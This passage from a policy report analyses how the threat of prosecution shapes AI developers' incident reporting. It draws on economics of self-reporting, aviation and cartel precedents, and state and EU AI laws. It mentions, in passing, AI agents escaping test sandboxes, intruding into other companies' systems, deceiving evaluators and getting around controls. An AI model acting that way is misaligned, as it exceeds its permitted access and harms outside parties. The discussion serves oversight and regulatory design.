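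## How the threat of prosecution changes what developers report

If nobody outside Company X learns of the failed test, the company pays nothing. Its staff usually know of a safety failure before any authority does, so enforcement depends heavily on whether they report it. The threat of prosecution makes it riskier to conceal a failure, but also riskier to report one honestly.

### Comparing the cost of a report with the cost of silence

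Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out the standard economic model of the decision to self-report. An authority catches an offender with probability *p* and imposes a penalty, *s*. An offender who confesses first receives a smaller but certain penalty, *r*. Offenders who care only about the expected penalty will confess if *r* is no more than *p × s*.

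If the authority sets *r* equal to *p × s*, offenders face the same expected penalty as before, so deterrence does not weaken, and the authority no longer has to investigate the people who confess. It must offer a discount of *s × (1 − p)*, so offences that are hard to detect need the largest discounts.

Suppose Company X expects a $40 million penalty if investigators catch it and thinks there is a 30 percent chance they will. Its expected penalty for staying silent is then $12 million. If it reports, it expects a fine of $7 million to $14 million, the range for a "near miss" under the Justice Department's policy. The table adds $10 million in claims from customers and victims, who can sue whether they learn of the failure from the company or from investigators.

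| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million fine if reported, 30 percent chance of detection | $14 million | $12 million | Silence |
| $7 million fine if reported, 30 percent chance | $7 million | $12 million | Reporting |
| $7 million fine plus $10 million in private claims, 30 percent chance | $17 million | $15 million | Silence |
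| The same fine and claims, 50 percent chance | $17 million | $25 million | Reporting |

Private claims give Company X a reason to stay silent, because it will certainly pay them if it reports but will pay them only 30 percent of the time if it does not. With these claims included, reporting becomes cheaper than staying silent once the chance of detection passes 34 percent.

Making a company give up its profits also makes reporting less attractive. If Company X must surrender its $20 million gain whether it reports or is caught, reporting costs $37 million, while silence costs $35 million on average, even with a 50 percent chance of detection. Prosecutors still have a good reason to take the gain, because otherwise a company could break the rules, confess and keep most of the profit.

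Companies do not always choose the option with the lower expected cost. Some would rather pay a certain $17 million than risk paying $50 million, and reporting promptly may also let someone limit the harm before the claims grow. Others stay silent even when reporting would be cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell suggest these companies may underestimate the risk or not realise they have broken a rule. In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts offered for reporting were often too small.

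### Why a company may stop looking

We have assumed so far that Company X knows what it has done. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that liability can discourage a company from finding out. Investigating its own staff deters some misconduct, which lowers the company's expected penalties, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct that still occurs, which raises those penalties.

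*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which a company pays a penalty of *F* for each offence the government detects. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects one offence in five, so the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × *F*, or *F*. Monitoring reduces the number of employees who break the law to three but raises the detection rate to one in two, so the company expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × *F*, or 1.5*F*, plus the cost of the monitoring.

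Monitoring prevents two offences in this example, yet the company is better off without it. A larger fine makes the problem worse, because it widens the gap between *F* and 1.5*F*. As a remedy, Arlen and Kraakman favour setting high penalties and reducing them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Those companies would still pay something, so that they bear the cost of the harm they cause.

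An AI developer faces a similar choice when it decides how many of its agents' logs to review. If an engineer opens a monitoring alert and forwards it, that alert could become the main evidence at a trial, whereas an unopened alert proves little about what managers knew. SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic risks only partly solves this problem, because a developer can satisfy a vaguely written framework with a shallow test.

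The analogy is imperfect. Monitoring deters employees because they fear punishment, whereas a developer that catches an agent misbehaving can retrain it or cut off its access, which may prevent far more incidents. An unmonitored agent could also damage the developer's own business. Developers therefore have strong reasons to look for problems even when they have no legal incentive to do so. Those reasons are weakest for dangers that would mainly harm outsiders, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

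### When a manager and the company want different things

Only individuals can go to prison for a violation, even when the company pays the fine. Suppose the manager who approved Company X's release would serve three years if a jury convicted him. He puts the chance of conviction at 10 percent if the company stays silent but 60 percent if it reports, because the Justice Department gives full credit only to companies that identify everyone involved. His expected prison time is therefore less than four months if the company stays silent and almost 22 months if it reports. He has a powerful reason to keep the test result from the company's directors, even if reporting would save Company X millions of dollars.

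Some programs try to solve this by protecting staff as well. Angelucci and Han, who study reporting schemes for corporate crime, observe that schemes for companies often protect employees who took part in the crime, while schemes for employees who report on their own are rare. The Corporate Enforcement Policy does not give a company's staff this protection.

An executive who had no part in the release has an incentive to report the problem, because concealing it may be the only crime she could commit. Two executives in California went to prison for failing to report a dangerous product made by Gree, a Chinese appliance manufacturer.

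US law requires companies to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission "immediately" about a product defect that could create a substantial hazard. Their directors, officers and agents personally have the same duty. Gree's dehumidifiers could overheat and catch fire. According to the Justice Department's *Gree Appliance Companies Charged with Failure to Report Dangerous Dehumidifiers*, senior staff learned of the defects in September 2012 and knew they had to report them. Gree's US subsidiary kept selling the machines for at least six more months. The Gree companies took about six months to report the fires and about nine to report the defects.

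Gree first paid a civil penalty of $15.45 million. In October 2021, two of its companies entered a deferred prosecution agreement and the US subsidiary agreed to plead guilty. The total penalty was $91 million, with the civil payment credited toward it. These were the first criminal cases against companies under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

Prosecutors also charged Charley Loh and Simon Chu, who ran the subsidiary and owned part of it. In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of conspiring to defraud the safety commission and of failing to report. It acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department. In June 2025 Loh received a sentence of 40 months and Chu 38, according to the department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. Prosecutors had sought up to ten years each. Judge Dale Fischer said the men had put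 their own finances above consumers' safety, Courthouse News reported. Both appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

The split verdict suggests why a specific reporting offence matters. The jury acquitted Loh and Chu of wire fraud but could still convict them of failing to report. None of the three state AI laws contains such an offence. A salaried manager at a large developer would not pay the company's fine, so prison may be the only penalty they would personally fear.

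The Gree case could also discourage some reports. The companies eventually reported, and their own reports helped show how long they had waited. A developer that misses SB 53's 15-day deadline might conclude that a report on day 100 would only prove its violation. Punishing late reports therefore gives companies a reason to report on time, but may persuade those already late to say nothing.

Companies can withhold information about a hazard for years. In November 2010, Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey company, told the same regulator that it knew of two fires involving its air conditioners and had stopped selling them. Prosecutors alleged that it knew of at least 16 fires and was still selling the air conditioners. A woman died after one of them caught fire in 2016, and the company did not recall the product until 2021. According to the Justice Department's *New Jersey Company Sentenced for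 Failing to Report Dangerously Defective Air Conditioners*, Royal Sovereign pleaded guilty in August 2025 and received an $8 million criminal fine in April 2026, in addition to a civil penalty of about $16 million, the legal maximum.

It is too early to tell whether these cases have made other manufacturers report sooner. Both companies hid the danger before anyone had gone to prison for that, so their conduct cannot show whether the threat works.

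### How whistleblowers change the odds

An employee who contacts the authorities can make the company's silence pointless. Suppose 20 people at Company X know about the failed test and each has a 2 percent chance of telling an authority. If they decide independently, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will. If there is also a 30 percent chance that outsiders discover the failure, the overall chance of detection is 53 percent.

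With the private claims included, silence then costs Company X about $26.6 million on average. Reporting is cheaper, at $24 million, even with the larger fine. In practice employees influence one another, so the real cost of silence could be higher or lower. The calculation still shows that keeping a secret becomes more expensive as more people learn it. A company might respond by telling fewer people about bad test results, which would make its models less safe.

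*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

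The difference suggests that rewards work, although healthcare companies differ from others in many ways, and the study could not include frauds that nobody exposed. Rewards may also strengthen the effect Arlen described. If any employee can take the results of an internal investigation to the government and be paid for them, the company has another reason not to investigate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and recommended whistleblower protections as one way to reduce it. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation but does not pay them for reporting. An engineer who expects to lose her career in a small industry may want more than legal protection from dismissal.

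### What happened when pilots gained protection

Since the 1970s, aviation regulators have experimented with protecting people who report safety problems. The longest-running program began in 1975, when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report hazards and mistakes. Most aviation organisations opposed it because they did not trust the FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences.

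A year later the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone. NASA removed the names, and the FAA waived penalties for everyone involved in a reported incident. The waiver did not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA sent reports of crimes to the Justice Department with the names attached. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) records that the new system drew more than 5,000 reports a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

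The FAA soon complained that the waiver was blocking enforcement actions. It had completed 324 against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but the waiver had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. John Burton, the congressman who led the House inquiry, replied that more than a quarter of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA about them in time. He attributed another 40 percent to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

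A 1979 compromise limited the waiver of penalties to the person who filed a report, and only if they had no earlier violation and could prove that they had filed within ten days. The FAA could still record the violation. Pilots' groups had warned that people would stop reporting if the FAA removed the waiver altogether, but reports continued under the narrower version. The annual total reached about 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and 94,302 in 2017, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

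Air traffic and public awareness of the program also grew, so the waiver does not explain the whole increase. About 42 percent of reports did not involve breaking rules. The waiver's effect in 1976 also cannot be separated from the effect of moving the reports to NASA. But the later growth is good evidence that people will report without complete immunity if they trust the organisation that receives the reports.

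In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal what pilots had reported. By the next year, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the regulator's directors (Christensen, 2007).

In 2001, the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory, barred officials from disclosing the reports, and barred prosecutors from using a report against the person who had filed it. Reports about flight operations rose by more than 75 percent over the next two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports in 2002. Almost a quarter of them came from air traffic control and described problems that had mostly gone unreported before.

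Denmark changed three rules at once, so nobody can say how much of the rise in reports came from the ban on prosecution. The earlier fall is easier to interpret because disclosure was the main change. It shows that publicity can reduce reporting even when no one faces a criminal charge.

The most direct evidence about prosecution comes from the Netherlands, though it is also the most limited. In 1998 the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw another aircraft ahead. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers in 2000. FlightGlobal cites the Dutch air traffic agency's account of incident reporting after the prosecution as evidence that punishment makes staff keep quiet. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said such cases create a "don't get caught" culture. Both the agency and Eurocontrol had an interest in protecting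 controllers, and one case cannot show how large the effect is.

Fear of prosecution is only one reason people don't report problems. In *Drawing the Line*, Hudson writes that people in aviation may also worry about looking unprofessional or bringing their superiors unwelcome news. Legal protection would not remove either worry.

### Polluters and cartels

Pilots mostly report their own honest mistakes. Companies that confess to pollution or price-fixing have more money at stake, and some of them broke the law on purpose.

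In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied which facilities disclosed violations under the EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that report themselves. Facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if the law gave them immunity for the violations they disclosed. Both results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model, because enforcement makes staying silent riskier and immunity reduces the penalties that follow from reporting.

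A regulator might still worry that companies confess to small violations to distract it from large ones. Toffel and Short tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) by comparing facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that had not. Regulators later inspected the disclosers less often. The disclosers' compliance and environmental performance nevertheless improved, which suggests that most had not abused the policy. However, companies chose whether to disclose, so better-run facilities may have been more willing to do so.

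Price-fixing is the strongest test of leniency because it is a deliberate crime that participants work hard to hide. In 1993 the US Justice Department promised not to prosecute the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began, and extended the promise to employees who cooperated. Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), analysed 20 years of federal cartel cases from before and after the change. He estimated that leniency raised the detection rate for cartels by 62 percent and reduced the rate at which new ones formed by 59 percent.

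Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller inferred these figures from the pattern of discovered ones. Cases rose soon after the new policy and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed old cartels and then deterred new ones. The program also depended on the threat of prosecution, because executives had little reason to hurry to confess unless they feared that a partner would confess first and leave them to face prison.

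### What carries over to AI developers

The main difficulty with AI is detecting violations. Hugging Face noticed that someone had broken into its systems, but a model that escapes from a test and harms nobody leaves no victim to complain. If outsiders had only a 5 percent chance of discovering such an escape, silence would cost Company X $2.5 million on average in the example with $10 million in private claims. Even if prosecutors promised not to fine the company, reporting would cost it the $10 million in claims.

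If reporting carried no fine, it would become the cheaper choice only when the chance of detection exceeded 20 percent. Leniency therefore cannot replace inspections, outside evaluators and whistleblowers. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) similarly argues that governments must detect misconduct reliably for the law to deter it, whether through penalties or social disapproval.

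SB 53's penalty gives developers little incentive to report. A developer that expects the maximum fine of $1 million and a 50 percent chance of detection saves $500,000 on average by reporting, and lawyers' fees alone could exceed that saving. Most of the financial threat comes from older laws on fraud and obstruction, which punish deception more readily than saying nothing.

Developers sometimes disclose more than penalties and claims alone would predict, as Anthropic and Meta did after their own agents' intrusions. The two companies may have expected the news to come out anyway, or valued the trust of customers and governments more than the money they risked. But a company can give these motives less weight when a disclosure threatens a major release.

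Aviation's confidential reporting systems are only a partial model for frontier AI because there are so few developers. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, and even Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders. If a regulator published an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking another company, readers would quickly guess whose agents they were. The regulator would have to keep the substance of some reports confidential, as well as the names.

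Cartel-style leniency is also less effective when applied to a single developer. Cartel members can report one another, but Company X can hide a failed test without a rival's help. The people who could report it first are its own employees, its contractors and any customers who have noticed the problem. When an employee reaches the Justice Department first, the Corporate Enforcement Policy's 120-day limit puts some of the same pressure on the company to report quickly.

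The aviation lesson that applies best to AI is the value of learning from near misses. Marc Baumgartner, then president of an international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, told FlightGlobal that car makers can learn from frequent accidents, whereas aviation has so few that it must rely on incident reports. AI developers are in a similar position because the disasters they most want to prevent have not happened yet. An engineer who saw an AI agent get around a control may know something that no regulator could find out alone.

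The evidence suggests that the threat of punishment makes people less candid about honest mistakes of this kind. The Danish and American figures both support this, although neither isolates the effect of prosecution. But when managers know of a danger and decide to hide it, the cartel and pollution studies support having a credible threat. Companies had little to gain from a promise of leniency if nobody was likely to punish them without it.

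The same AI incident can involve both a blameless failure and deliberate misconduct. At Company X, it may have been nobody's fault that a user found an unexpected way around the safeguard, but someone chose to leave the failed test out of the report. The engineer who first notices a problem has to decide whether to write it down before she knows whether a prosecutor will see it as blameless or deliberate. Her lawyer may not be able to tell her either, because AI safety law is so new.

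## Writing incident-reporting rules that can coexist with prosecution

A reporting rule can resolve some of the engineer's uncertainty by stating in advance who will read her account and what they may do with it. The AI laws passed so far are clearer about who will read a report than about how they may use it.

### What authorities may do with a filed report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival cannot get one just by asking the state. But the Public Records Act does not affect the rights of people in a lawsuit, so a customer suing Company X could still demand the report from the company. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may also send it to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must first "strongly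 consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity, a list that does not include the risk of incriminating someone.

SB 53's reporting section does not limit the use of a report in court, so a federal prosecutor who received Company X's report could offer it as evidence against the company. The section's list of recipients doesn't include county district attorneys, who bring most criminal cases in California, or the attorneys general of other states. If a court treated that list as complete, these officials would have to get the report some other way, such as by subpoena.

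New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act exempts reports from the state's public-records law and lets the new office that receives them pass them on. The office "may consider, at its discretion" the risks that California's officials must consider. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can also make rules. It could probably use that power to ask for more detail, but an agency rule alone is unlikely to keep a report out of a criminal trial.

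Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive confidential. But it does not stop them from exchanging information with one another, and it preserves any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the article also lets the Commission share reports with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. A report filed in the EU could therefore reach US regulators.

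The EU's voluntary code of practice asks for much more than SB 53. A developer that signs it agrees to describe the chain of events, the model's part in them and the root cause, including any safeguard that failed, and to send updates until a final report. The code does not restrict how the Commission uses these details, and the Commission can also fine the developer.

| | Who receives the report | Protection from public requests | Limit on use in court |
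|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from the public-records law | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from the public-records law | Apparently none |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Confidential under Article 78 | None in the act; national law and the right to silence may add one |
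| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | National regulators | Confidential under Article 78 | The same |

California has published very little about the reports it has received. Its portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public, but in August 2026 the portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gave no count of them. SB 53 requires anonymised annual summaries, but only from January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later and must also include recommendations for any changes needed to that state's act.

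Companies had not reported much before these laws either. A Stanford group studied 13 AI companies in 2025 and found only three regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has since become more open, and CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes disclosures the company made in September 2026. So far, the public has learned more about AI incidents from developers and victims than from the state office that collects reports.

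### Confidentiality

A developer that expects to see its report in a newspaper has good reason to write as little as possible. Reports to Denmark's aviation regulator fell by half after a disclosure law opened them to the public. Publication can also help attackers if the report describes an unfixed weakness.

Secrecy has drawbacks, though. Arnold and Llerena observe that outside experts, including employees of rival developers, worked out much of the Hugging Face intrusion's significance by debating it in public. Other companies may also need a warning. If one developer's agents escape through a flaw in widely used software, every developer that uses it is at risk until someone tells them.

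A drafter can address both concerns by listing the permitted uses of a report, instead of only exempting it from public-records requests. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure does this. The government may use a report to respond to threats and to prosecute crimes arising from the attack, but nobody may use the report itself as evidence in court. The ban also covers drafts and messages a company created solely to prepare the report. Records that already existed, such as logs, remain available.

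Copying that clause into an AI law would be a mistake, because in a case like Company X's the drafts may show who removed the failed test. The protection should end if prosecutors show a judge good evidence that someone knowingly falsified the final report.

Excessive confidentiality is hard to detect because the evidence of it is also confidential. The clearest sign would be a developer suffering the same failure that another developer had suffered months earlier and already reported. The authority should therefore publish both the number of reports it has received and the number of warnings it has issued.

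### Immunity for the person who writes the report

Use immunity would let an engineer describe a failure without worrying that a prosecutor will read her words to a jury. Some environmental laws already give this protection to people who report spills. Germany has a broader version for data breaches. European law requires companies to notify the authorities of a breach, but German authorities may use the notice to prosecute or impose a fine only if whoever had to send it consents.

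The drafter can bar prosecutors from using the report itself at the writer's trial (direct use), or also bar them from using whatever investigators found by following it up (derivative use). The broader ban is more reassuring, but almost everything investigators learn about a hidden AI incident may trace back to the report, so the ban could ruin a prosecution the way Oliver North's immunized testimony to Congress ruined the case against him.

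A ban on direct use is the better choice for a compulsory report. It prevents prosecutors from using an honest writer's account as a confession, but they can still use the logs, emails and other witnesses. It also gives a guilty manager little reason to volunteer to write the report, since his emails could still convict him. The company should get no immunity, because it has no privilege against self-incrimination to replace and can choose a writer who was not involved.

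State lawmakers face two further obstacles. Under California's constitution, a new law that keeps relevant evidence out of criminal cases generally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A state also cannot control what evidence federal prosecutors use. *Murphy* bars them from using testimony that a state compels from someone with a valid privilege against self-incrimination, but a court that treated an AI report like the driver's accident report in *Byers* would probably find that the writer had no such privilege. California could respond by sharing reports with the federal government only under a written agreement to respect the immunity.

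If people were abusing the immunity, reports would arrive just after a subpoena, a journalist's call or an internal complaint, and they would come from the managers who made the decisions rather than the engineers who noticed the problem. A rule can reduce this abuse by denying immunity for a voluntary report when the person filing it knows that an authority has already discovered the misconduct.

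### Who should receive the report

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicines. They found that a single system rarely both helps people learn from incidents and holds companies to account. Accountability requires the possibility of punishment, but people will not volunteer their mistakes to a regulator that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems, for instance a confidential one for industry staff and another for public complaints that can lead to an audit.

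Several reporting systems can also collect more information than a single one. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary programs, for groups such as pilots, mechanics and flight attendants. Wei and Heim cite a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which found that air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7 percent that someone else had filed first. An AI incident can involve a developer, a cloud provider, a customer and a victim, each with different records, so the rules should let all of them report.

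A good argument against separation is that an office that only collects reports may have no power to stop a danger. Arnold and Llerena warn that information has little value if it is held by an agency with limited authority. Separation could also leave both bodies short of expertise, because few officials understand frontier models.

California has only partly separated receiving incident reports from enforcing the law. Its emergency office receives the reports and its attorney general sues, but SB 53 also lets the attorney general pass reports on, which implies that the office shares them with him. The European AI Office does both jobs. A workable compromise is for a safety office to receive every report and send it to the enforcer only in defined cases, such as actual harm to outsiders or evidence that someone lied.

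If incident reports reach prosecutors too easily, reporting will drop soon after a prosecutor first quotes one in an indictment. If the rules restrict sharing too much, the attorney general will learn of a deliberate cover-up from the press, months after the safety office received a report of it.

### Credit for a report the law required

A developer that reports an incident often exposes its own earlier breach, such as failing to build a promised safeguard. If the penalty for that breach were the same whether or not it reported, staying silent would be rational. This is a reason to lower the penalty for developers that report, even though rewarding a company for obeying the law looks odd.

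Suppose Company X would pay $1 million for the earlier breach and thinks the state has a 30 percent chance of discovering it. Silence would cost the company $300,000 on average, so by Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning the state would have to cut the penalty by 70 percent to make reporting cost no more than silence. If the company also faced a second $1 million penalty for failing to report, silence would cost $600,000 on average and a 40 percent cut would be enough. A compulsory rule that the state enforces can therefore offer less credit for reporting than a voluntary program.

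Companies also worry about private lawsuits, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether reporting adds to that risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Thierer, a critic of a broad federal database, said that reports could open companies to litigation. A speaker for the Future Society, a nonprofit, replied that a well-designed system lowers the risk because a company that has reported, learned and improved can show a court that it acted reasonably. Both may be right, because a report helps a developer that fixed the problem afterwards but harms one that kept reporting the same failure.

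Credit for speed alone produces punctual but uninformative reports. They would arrive just before the deadline, in the same careful legal phrases, and the authority would have to ask basic questions about each one. The founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, argues that progress on safety data now depends on bringing companies' legal and engineering departments closer together. A rule could encourage this by giving most of the credit for content: the earlier warnings, the test results and the names of the model versions. The authority could check this content by comparing a sample of reports with the logs.

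Congress should also avoid requiring developers to report incidents to the Justice Department, because a compulsory report would not count as voluntary under the department's Corporate Enforcement Policy. If the law required reports to a safety agency instead, a developer that also told prosecutors might still receive a declination.

### Time to correct a mistake

Early reports are often wrong, because a developer that must report within 72 hours may not yet know which model was responsible. SB 53 allows a developer to file an amended report but does not protect the developer from a penalty for the original. New York has recognised the problem only for models modified by an outsider. In that situation, according to Governor Hochul's approval memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, the developer may describe in its report the limits of what it knows about the incident.

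US vehicle-safety law goes further. Congress added section 30170 of title 49 of the US Code in 2000, after deadly failures of Firestone tyres. The section allows up to 15 years in prison for someone who lies to the safety regulator in a required report, or hides information from it, with the specific intention of misleading it about defects that have caused death or serious injury. But it also contains a correction clause. The person escapes the section's criminal penalties on two conditions:

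- When they broke the rule, they did not know that doing so would result in an accident causing death or serious injury.
- They correct the report, or file the missing one, within a reasonable time, which the regulator has set at 30 days.

The clause is generous because it can cover a deliberate lie. Forgiving the lie would give a frightened employee who has misled a regulator a reason to tell the truth later. But a company could also file a false report and correct it only if someone noticed.

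The clause also protects people only from charges under section 30170, so prosecutors can turn to other laws. It might have done little to help Cruise. The company corrected its first report after 31 days, one day past the limit, and prosecutors charged it under the general law on falsifying records, which the clause does not cover.

For AI incidents, a correction period should fully cover honest errors and omissions. If the company lied deliberately, a prompt correction could count strongly in favour of leniency without guaranteeing it. The period should end once the company knows that an authority or a journalist has found the error. Corrections that cluster on the last day or follow press inquiries would also be a sign of abuse. It would be just as suspicious if a company never made corrections, since honest first reports of complicated events usually need some.

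### Criminal penalties for lying and hiding

If an incident-reporting rule carries lighter consequences for most mistakes, it also needs a credible threat against people who exploit that leniency. Existing law may not provide that threat when a report goes only to a state, so the rule should create its own offence.

The offence should cover anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in a required report or omits a fact that the rule required. The ban on omissions works only if the rule lists every fact whose concealment lawmakers want to punish, because, as *Safavian* showed, concealment is hard to prosecute without a legal duty to disclose. SB 53 does not require reports to include the cause of an incident or earlier warnings, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that leaving them out was a crime.

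Even a narrow offence may frighten honest people, who know that an omission can look deliberate in hindsight. As a safeguard, section 30170 lets prosecutors bring a case under it only if the Secretary of Transportation asks them to. An AI law could give its safety office the same role, so that people who understand model testing would first decide whether an omission could plausibly have been an honest mistake. But an office on good terms with developers might never ask for a prosecution.

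A company can also evade the offence by keeping the signatory uninformed. Signs of this would be junior staff signing reports about decisions made far above them, a different signatory each time, and managers discussing bad test results only by phone. The rule should require the signatory to ask the people who ran the relevant tests and those who approved the release, and to list whom they asked. Anyone who lied to the signatory would then commit the offence.

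### Near misses

Wei and Heim define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation already relies on reports of such events. Gomez and others compared SB 53 with the EU AI Act and found no duty to report near misses, no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible (cited in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

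Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs. A developer running thousands of agents might see far more such near misses, and requiring it to report each one within days would overwhelm the safety office with trivial cases.

Periodic reports would suit near misses better. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let companies anonymise and combine reports, so that no company is put at a disadvantage for looking hard for problems. They would also require a minimum standard of risk assessment, because otherwise a company could have less to report simply by testing less.

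The harder choice is whether to promise that near-miss reports will not lead to penalties. European aviation law offers tested wording for such a promise. Subject to national criminal law, EU member states must not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches that they know about only because someone reported them. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. An AI version could protect a developer whose agent escapes in an unexpected way, but not one that ignores repeated escapes.

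A protected channel for near misses gives companies a reason to report serious incidents as near misses. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so a developer might have called it one. The definition of a near miss should therefore exclude any event in which a model entered or damaged someone else's system. Outside complaints can then reveal misclassification, such as when a victim reports an intrusion that the developer had filed as a near miss. A large developer that reports no near misses in a year is probably not looking for them.

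### What researchers and developers have proposed

These choices matter only if the rule covers the right events. Arnold and Llerena think that SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois require developers to reach difficult conclusions too early. Before a company can decide whether it must report a deceptive model, it has to establish that the model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has materially increased, even though reporting is meant to help the government find out such things. Arnold and Llerena would instead make the duty depend on whether an event was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in dangerous fields or exposed a security failure. In urgent cases, the company would send a simple notice first and a full report after it had dealt with the incident.

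Their list of unanswered questions about Hugging Face is a good guide to what the full report should contain. The list covers how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether similar incidents had happened before. They add that under present laws, a company that volunteers such answers attracts more scrutiny than one that doesn't.

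The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote in November 2026 also calls on California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and describes how the state sorts that information as one of the early decisions that will shape the system for years. Officials will have to decide which reports need a same-day response and which can wait. SB 53 gives little guidance on this, since it requires the emergency office to review every developer's report but lets it ignore those from the public.

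California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations announced on November 18 to expand incident reporting, set safety standards that all AI companies must follow, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. The shutdown power would give developers another reason to delay reporting, since a report could lead the state to shut down their best model. The law should therefore let the state consider whether a developer reported promptly when it decides how long a shutdown lasts.

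Some researchers think rules for frontier developers are too narrow. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase (2025) set out standard contents for mandatory reports, which they think should also inform voluntary and citizen reports. Standard contents would let an authority compare incidents across companies and make missing facts easier to notice.

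*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes a danger that SB 53's computing threshold misses. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that openly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When such a model causes harm, it may not be run by a frontier developer, so the victims may be the only people able to report the incident. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting.

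In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) criticises SB 53 for a different omission. The law's definition of a deceptive-model incident mentions the model and the evaluator but not whoever else prompted, deployed or configured the model. These people matter most to a prosecutor, but demanding their names and reasons on a compulsory form would invite a challenge based on *Marchetti*. A drafter can reduce that risk by asking the company only for roles and decisions, and leaving investigators to establish names and motives by other means.

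Incident reports cannot include information that a developer never recorded. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier developers. Evaluators who observe the tests directly could tell an authority whether the incident reports it receives are complete. However, staff might be less candid if they came to see the evaluators as informants, so the law would need to state what evaluators must pass on and to whom.

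### The rule for Company X, redrafted

SB 53 required only a few basic facts from Company X. A better rule could read as follows:

1. Before releasing a model, the company tests every safeguard that its framework promises. If it releases the model despite a failed test, it tells the safety office within 72 hours.
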